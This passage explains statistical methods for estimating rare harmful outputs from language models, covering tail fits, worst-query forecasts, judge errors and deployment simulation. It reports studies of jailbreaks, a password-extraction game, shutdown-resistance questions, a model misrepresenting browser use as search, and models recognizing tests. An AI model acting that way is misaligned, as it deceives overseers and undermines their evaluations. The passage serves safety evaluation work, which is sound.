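The logit of 0% or 100% is infinite, however, and sessions of 20 outputs often have one of those rates. Analysts usually add half an output to both the harmful and the harmless counts. This keeps the values finite, but it also determines how far out the worst sessions lie.

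### Checking a fit

The simplest check is a quantile plot of the sorted excesses against the values the fitted curve predicts. A good fit gives roughly a straight line. A formal alternative is the Anderson–Darling test, which measures the gap between the data and the curve, with extra weight on the tails. The evaluator should also refit the tail at several neighbouring thresholds, because ξ should stay about the same if the model is right.

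Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows that any one of these checks can be misleading. Zhou wanted to know whether ξ could distinguish models with similar averages and similar tail averages. Four open-weight models completed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead to offensive text, and a classifier called Detoxify scored each completion from 0 to 1.

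A pilot used 2,000 prompts, which left 100 scores above the 95th percentile. Adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed the Anderson–Darling test in every condition. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, so nearly all of the apparent effect was due to chance.

In the larger sample, values of ξ between 0.9 and 1.2 suggested very heavy tails, but three of the four models failed the fit test because the most toxic completions piled up at the maximum score of 1. After a logit transform, and with a threshold at the 99th percentile, all four models passed and ξ was between −0.18 and zero.

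The choice of threshold nearly produced another false result. One pair of models appeared to differ in the shape parameter ξ at the 97th percentile, but not at the other four thresholds, which ranged from the 95th to the 99th. Zhou rejected the finding because ξ was not stable across neighbouring thresholds.

These results come from one set of prompts and four models, and the study tested differences in shape, not the accuracy of a predicted percentile. Zhou does not claim that the generalized Pareto distribution is unsuitable for language models. The paper's sample-size formula applies more widely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in ξ, an evaluator needs about 393 observations above the threshold for each model, which requires about 7,860 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 31,400 prompts.

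With 100 sessions and five above the threshold, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 1.8, far more than the whole range of shapes in the table above. The worst session also gives little evidence about the shape. In that example, with ten sessions above the threshold, the highest rate has a median of 39% if ξ is −0.3, 47% if it is zero and 62% if it is 0.3. If ξ is zero, however, the highest rate falls between 36% and 66% in 80% of evaluations, so 39% or 62% would not be unusual. A rate above 53% would rule out a ξ of −0.3, but only if the evaluator knew that σ was ten points.

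### Forecasting the worst query

In the best-known use of extreme-value theory in this field, Jones and colleagues used a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries. Their method is simpler than the generalized Pareto fit because they assume the shape of the tail instead of estimating it.

They first convert each query's elicitation probability p into an elicitation score:

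ψ = −log(−log p)

The score has no upper or lower limit, and it spreads out probabilities close to zero. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. The method assumes that in the upper tail, the logarithm of this share is a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. This is an exponential tail, the case where ξ is zero. The researchers call their approach the Gumbel-tail method, after the Gumbel distribution, which the maximum of many such scores approaches.

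The line is fitted to the ten highest of the m scores in the evaluation. The highest score has an estimated share of 1/(m + 1) above it, the second-highest 2/(m + 1), and so on. Ordinary least squares then gives a and b.

The forecast follows from the definition of Q(n), the score that one query in n exceeds. Its share is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Since log(1/n) is −log n, solving for Q(n) gives

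Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The last line of the paper's derivation has −b where it should have +b. This is probably a misprint, because using −b would have ruined the forecasts. The corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

In an invented example, the line passes through a probability of one in a million for the one-in-100 query and one in 10,000 for the one-in-1,000 query. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the base-10 logarithm of the probability by two-thirds, so it goes from −6 to −4, then to −2.67 and −1.78. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore a probability of about 1.7%. With the misprinted sign, it would be 99.6%.

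The theory does not prove that the tail has this shape, because maxima can approach any of three types of distribution. The case for the Gumbel rests partly on an analogy. In language model training, the logarithm of the prediction error tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of computing power. The researchers suggest that trying more queries is a little like training for longer, because both are ways to search for a higher probability of a given text. They leave testing the other two types to future work.

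### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries. In most experiments, the behaviour they tested for was producing one specific harmful sentence, or a keyword within it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

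They divided the queries into separate evaluation and deployment sets, then used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores, which makes −log p lognormal. This baseline differs from the distribution in the first table, where the harm rates themselves are lognormal.

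The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the lognormal baseline. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low 34% of the time, and the baseline forecast was too low 72% of the time. The frequency of underestimates may matter more for a safety decision than the average error, because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

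The researchers also report that the Gumbel-tail forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. If that covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

Larger evaluations improved the Gumbel-tail forecasts. The baseline's error barely changed for the worst query and rose for behaviour frequency, the share of queries with a probability above a chosen cut-off. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude.

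| Evaluation queries | Worst query, Gumbel-tail | Worst query, lognormal | Behaviour frequency, Gumbel-tail | Behaviour frequency, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.76 | 4.04 |

With only 100 evaluation queries, the advantage over the baseline for the worst query is small. In forecasts for 10,000 queries, the baseline had a slightly lower error (2.10 against 2.15).

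The difference is much larger for behaviour frequency. The researchers made these forecasts mainly where no evaluation query had crossed the cut-off, using 1,000 random evaluation sets for each substance. When the tail is steep, a curve that is slightly too low at the extreme percentiles makes a query above the cut-off seem thousands of times rarer than it is. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts over all the evaluation sets halved their error, but a developer normally has only one set.

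The method also did better than the baseline on aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers every query once. This risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce harm. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the method's average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

A smaller experiment more closely resembled an ordinary evaluation. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 for the hardest topics, and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere in the answer. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when they used the highest probability in the evaluation set as the estimate.

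They also tried multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, with 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). For the worst system prompt on a single question, the average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they averaged over random groups of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

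The paper acknowledges several limitations. Ten scores determine the line, so a different evaluation set can give a very different forecast, and the method provides no uncertainty estimate. The evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, whereas real users and attackers change their behaviour. The deployment sets were also at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets and contained far fewer than billions of queries.

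The method is also difficult to apply to session harm rates because a rate of 0% has a score of minus infinity. Model B has only eight sessions with a rate above 0%, so the evaluator could not fit a line to the ten highest scores. The method requires a measure of risk that varies even between sessions in which nothing harmful happened.

### Later tests of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts and found it too low for all eleven models. The prompts were ones marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The models were versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The risk was the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word.

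In one example, which the researchers chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 others. The eleven failures show that the earlier tendency to overestimate does not hold for every set of queries. They are not independent evidence, though, because the tests used the same kind of prompt and the same measure of risk for every model.

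Schwarzer and Niekum also explain why the forecast can be too high or too low. It depends on the logarithms of the estimated shares for the ten highest scores. These logarithms are wrong on average, even though the shares themselves are correct on average, and this usually makes the forecast too high. With 44 evaluation tasks, 891 deployment tasks and a perfectly straight tail, the average forecast matches the worst of about 2,400 tasks instead of 891. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias.

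Random error remains large after the bias is removed. In the same example, the typical (root-mean-square) error before correction is equivalent to misjudging the number of deployment tasks by a factor of 25. The corrections reduce this factor only to about 14, even when the assumed shape is exactly right.

A curved tail adds another error. The forecast is too low when scores keep rising faster than the line, as in the lognormal example above, and too high when they level off.

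The most dangerous error comes from a rare group of queries that the evaluation missed. One experiment used a password game in which users try to make a model reveal a secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. An evaluation of 44 prompts misses all of these attacks 87% of the time, but 891 deployment prompts include at least one 94% of the time. When the evaluation misses them, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts, and no other method of fitting it can correct for the missing attacks.

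A shift in the queries has a similar effect. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line only to the mildest family of attacks and used it to forecast the others, the average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of difference and still have very different extremes.

Their own remedy is to train the model so that its tail follows the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst risk. In a version without a safeguard against raising risk, however, training made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest probability of revealing the password from about 11% to over 50%.

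### What an assumption buys

Assuming the correct distribution can greatly reduce the number of sessions needed. If true session rates were exponentially distributed and the evaluator could measure them exactly, the best estimate of P95 would be 3.0 times the sample mean. Because that estimate uses every session, it would be as precise as a sample P95 from 2.1 times as many sessions. The ratio rises to 4.7 at P99 and 21 at P99.9.

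Assuming the wrong distribution causes little error at P95. Suppose the rates are lognormal, with a mean and standard deviation of 1% each, as in the first table. The exponential estimate of P95 then averages 3.0%, while the true value is 2.8%. This 0.2-point error is smaller than the standard error of 0.3 points with 100 sessions.

At P99.9, the estimate averages 6.9% when the true value is 9.3%. A typical 95% interval runs from 5.6% to 8.3%, and almost nine in ten such intervals miss the true value. With more sessions, even more intervals miss it, because they narrow around an estimate that is too low.

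The distribution-free methods avoid that risk, but with 100 sessions they give no useful upper limit on P99.9, since Wilks's formula requires 2,995 sessions. The evaluator must either assume a distribution or leave the figure out.

A third option is to collect more data from the tail. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure rare harmful answers more efficiently. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes RARETRAP, a method for studying rare behaviour across prompts without access to a model's internal workings. According to the paper, searching for the worst prompts shows how a model fails but not how often, unless the evaluator first specifies the distribution that prompts come from. RARETRAP is meant to estimate this frequency and describe the most severe prompts.

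For P95 from 100 sessions, the rank interval is the better choice, because the assumption saves relatively few sessions and the data can't confirm it. For P99.9, an evaluator could fit several curves that the data do not rule out and report the full range of estimates. If some of those estimates are unacceptably high, that is a good reason to run more sessions. Low estimates from every curve are much weaker evidence of safety, because all the curves could have missed the same rare group.

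## Judge errors and unrepresentative sessions

A tail-percentile estimate can be precise and still wrong, because the judge mislabels outputs or because the test sessions differ from real use. Running more sessions doesn't reduce either error, and a bootstrap of the session harm rates can't reveal them, since every resample draws from the same sessions with the same labels.

### False alarms and missed harms

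Suppose a model never causes harm, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its outputs at random. A session of 20 outputs then has no flags with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%, one flag with probability 17%, and more with probability 1.7%. P95 is therefore 5%, although the true value is 0%. With 100 sessions, the sample P95 is 5% in about 99% of evaluations, so the wrong estimate is also very stable. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.26% makes P95 positive. Longer sessions reduce the error but don't remove it. P95 is 2.5% with 200 outputs per session and approaches 1% as sessions get longer.

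False alarms may also cluster by subject. If sessions about medicine make up 6% of the test, and the judge flags one in six of their outputs and nothing else, it still flags 1% of outputs overall. But P95 rises from 5% to 10%, and P99 from 10% to 25%.

Missed harms can lower the estimate. Suppose 6% of sessions are harmful, each with a harm rate of 60%, and the judge doesn't recognize the kind of harm in a fifth of them. The judge then finds harm in only 4.8% of sessions, and P95 falls from 60% to 0%.

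The effect is milder if the judge misses harmful outputs at random. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags. A session with a true harm rate of r has an expected observed rate of

s r + f(1 − r)

With s at 70% and f at 1%, a true rate of 0% is measured as 1% on average, 50% as 35.5%, and 100% as 70%. Safe sessions therefore look worse than they are, and dangerous ones look better. The P95 of Model B, which has eight harmful sessions, would fall from 50% to about 35%.

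### Correcting for known error rates

The same relation holds for all outputs together. If the judge flags a share p of them, solving for the true share gives

(p − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it this way for AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the estimate is correct on average if the evaluator knows s and f. In practice, the evaluator estimates both from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also labelled.

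If a judge with a sensitivity (s) of 80% and a false-alarm rate (f) of 1% flags 2% of outputs (p), the corrected rate is 1.3%. For rare harms, the corrected rate depends heavily on f. If the judge flagged two of 200 harmless outputs in the calibration set, the exact 95% interval for f is 0.1% to 3.6%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0% to 2.4%. The correction is also unstable when the judge is weak, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), because s − f is then small. With s at 30% and f at 20%, a one-point error in p changes the corrected rate by ten points.

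An interval for a corrected rate should include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, does this by resampling its 82 papers 10,000 times and, each time, redrawing the judge's sensitivity and specificity (the share of negatives it labels correctly) from binomial distributions. The researchers acknowledge that this assumes the error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs the judge classified.

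The formula corrects an overall share but not a percentile. For the harmless model above, with a judge that misses nothing, it would turn a P95 of 5% into (5% − 1%)/99%, or 4.0%, when the correct answer is 0%. Some sessions get more false alarms than others by chance, and subtracting the average number from every session doesn't remove that variation.

An evaluator has three better options. One is to calculate the P95 that a harmless model would get from the same judge, which is 5% here, and compare the observed P95 with it. Another is to account for judge errors in the beta-binomial model by replacing each session's true rate θ with sθ + f(1 − θ) before fitting. The third is to apply the correction to the share of sessions above a fixed limit, using error rates measured on whole sessions that people have labelled.

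### Why ordinary validation can fail in the tail

Anthropic's guide recommends checking AI judges against human judgment, but when harm is rare, a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge's flags are correct. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate agrees with people on 98.8% of outputs, yet 55% of the outputs it flags are harmless. Sessions near P95 have the most flags, so they are likely to contain a disproportionate share of these false alarms.

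Judges may also be less accurate on the unusual outputs that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on four models' responses to harmful requests, made in five different ways, and compared the labels with the verdicts of four AI judges. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the tested model and the subject. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request, which gives a judge many opportunities for a false alarm. The study found that much of this attack's apparent success came from such errors.

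The near-chance result applies to difficult cases, because the researchers labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged. For the same reason, the study can't show how much harm that judge missed.

Harm that develops over several turns is especially easy to miss. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed food-ordering agent. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic check reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In one scenario, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then asked to confirm the order anyway. The final reply can look safe to anyone who doesn't remember what is in the cart.

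The judge flagged many of the problems. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the cart. But its scoring scheme had no category for such defects, so 113 of the 114 went under "brand voice". The check that could block a release did not use the judge's scores. This is a small study of one company's system, and much of the failure came from how the parts were connected. Zhang and colleagues also point out that no correction can help when the observed rate is zero, because if f is also zero, the formula gives zero whatever the sensitivity.

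In the running example, one person could read the ten worst sessions, 200 outputs in all, and remove the false alarms that affect P95 most. Finding missed harms requires reading sessions that the judge passed. If 30 of these are chosen at random and all are harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of passed sessions that contain harm is still 9.5%.

### Changing the judge

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results depend on the judge. The researchers used Garak, an open-source program that attacks language models with prepared prompts and reports the share of attacks that succeed. Most of its built-in judges follow fixed rules, such as searching an answer for certain phrases. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models, three times each, with up to 100 prompts per category. They then gave the same answers, about 23,000,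 to a second judge, the language model Grok 4.1, with general instructions for recognizing a successful attack.

The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of answers in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

To find out which judge was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the answers in the 22 unstable categories. Garak's own judges agreed with its labels 72% of the time, and Grok did so 89% of the time. For requests to write malware, the figures were 21% and 95%, but Garak's judges did better than Grok in four categories. A majority vote of three AI judges matched GPT-5.2's labels 88% of the time, slightly less often than Grok alone.

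These accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2 judging answers correctly. The first author labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 had wrongly counted ten attacks as successful and missed four successful ones.

The paper also reports that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. This is a worst case, because it uses the whole disagreement rate between Grok and GPT-5.2 as the possible error. If two judges disagree on 20% of answers, but equally often in each direction, the success rate is the same under both.

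P95 could still change in that case, because the flags would move between sessions. A developer comparing two versions of a model should therefore use the same judge for both. The judge may still make more mistakes on one version's writing style, so the developer should also check its error rates on each version.

### The mix of sessions

A percentile also depends on who the users are. Suppose 99% of ordinary users' sessions contain no harm, and the other 1% have a harm rate of 10%. Half of hostile users' sessions contain no harm, and the rest are equally likely to have a harm rate of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%. The model is the same in every row:

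| Share of sessions with hostile users | Mean harm rate | P95 | Tail average, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 30% | 42% |
| 40% | 6.1% | 40% | 48% |

Raising the share of hostile users from 10% to 20% triples P95. Safety tests often include a far larger share of hostile users than real services have, so that there is enough harm to study. The P95 from such a test reflects the test's mix of users and can't be read as the level of harm that 95% of real conversations stay below.

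### Simulated conversations that stop too early

Simulated users can differ from real ones in less obvious ways. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations with a customer-service agent that handles card deliveries for the Brazilian bank Nubank. It used 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of the agent.

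The simulation stopped every conversation after eight user turns, and a quarter of them reached that limit. In production, the 95th percentile of conversation length was ten turns. A failure that occurs only from the ninth turn onwards would not appear in the simulation, however many conversations the bank ran. It could still affect more than 5% of real customers and so raise the true P95.

The simulation produced too few very short and very long conversations, but its conversations were longer on average, with a median of six user turns compared with three in production. Simulated customers also wrote more, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. Comparing average lengths would therefore not have revealed the shortage of long conversations.

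Alcobaça and colleagues use the simulation to screen new versions before a live trial, and say it does not need to reproduce production rates exactly. The simulation ranked the best and worst of the four versions correctly but swapped the middle two. For the worst version, the average failure rate over five criteria was 56% in simulation and 44% in production. An error of that size may be acceptable for choosing which version to try next, but is too large for estimating a percentile.

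### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses real conversations with an earlier model instead of inventing users. It cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply, which a grader checks for misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes tests on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

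The researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the production results. The main results use the second set. Forecasts for two earlier releases were retrospective.

The comparison with standard tests covers disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, over three releases. The standard tests used prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. When the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the standard tests in 7 of 13 (54%). Over all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation was correct in 20 cases and the standard tests in 16.

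Predicting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

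The method is unsuited to very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour also takes more than one case. The researchers assumed their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. They calculated that with 700,000 conversations they could reliably detect only kinds with a rate above about 0.003%, which would be expected to produce about 20 cases.

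Deployment Simulation also forecasts the rate per reply, not a session percentile. The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so there is no whole session to score. The published rates suggest that the tail of ordinary use can be mild. Sexual content, the most common disallowed category, appeared in 110 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. At that rate, at most 2.2% of 20-reply conversations would contain any, so P95 for that category would be 0%. The figures exclude business customers, software developers' traffic and users who don't share their data.

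### Models that recognize tests

Even a test with the right mix of users can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

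The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

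Recognizing a test may not change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarizes mixed evidence. One study found that models shifted towards what they took to be the training objective when they believed they were being observed. Another compared how often models complied with requests when they did and did not believe they were observed, and found a difference of more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models. A third found that mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour. An evaluator can check a particular model by rerunning some scenarios without the obvious signs of a test and comparing the harm rates.

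### Reweighting sessions and its limits

If the test has the wrong proportions of known session types, the evaluator can reweight the sessions. Suppose 40 of the 100 sessions have hostile users, who account for only 5% of real use. Each hostile session gets a weight of 5%/40, or 0.125%, and each ordinary one gets 95%/60, or 1.58%. The evaluator then sorts the sessions by harm rate and adds up their weights, starting from the lowest rate. P95 is the harm rate of the session at which the total reaches 95%. For the model in the table above, reweighting would usually change the result from about 40% to the correct 0%.

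Including extra hostile sessions and then reweighting can also make the estimate more precise. In this example, 2% of real sessions have a harm rate above 10%. With 100 sessions drawn from real use, the estimate of that share would have a standard error of 1.4 points. With 40 hostile sessions and reweighting, the standard error is 0.4 points, which would otherwise take about 1,300 sessions. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures in future versions of their method.

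That calculation assumes that ordinary sessions never exceed 10%, which can't be established from 60 sessions. Even if none of the 60 exceeds 10%, the true share of ordinary sessions that do could be as high as 4.9%, with 95% confidence. Ordinary sessions make up 95% of real use, so they could add up to 4.6 percentage points to the 2%.

Reweighting can't supply sessions that the test never included. Nubank could give its short simulated conversations more weight to match the real median, but that wouldn't add any conversations longer than eight turns. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had a similar gap when they replayed public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, most of them short. The predictions were useful for ordinary chat, but errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviour most closely tied to agent tasks, which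 were largely absent from the older data.

Weighting sessions by type of user also cannot correct for users who change their behaviour after the release. Suppose hostile users still account for 10% of sessions, but they share their most effective attack until every hostile session has a harm rate of 50%. P95 rises from 10% to 50%, but the weights stay the same. Users may also bring new kinds of task to a more capable model. Williams and colleagues found that changes in users' conversations caused only moderate errors between successive GPT-5 models, but they caution that this may not hold when a model gains substantially new abilities.

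Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week within a single release than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the system. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available, and they repeat the measurements on real traffic after release to see how far off the forecasts were.
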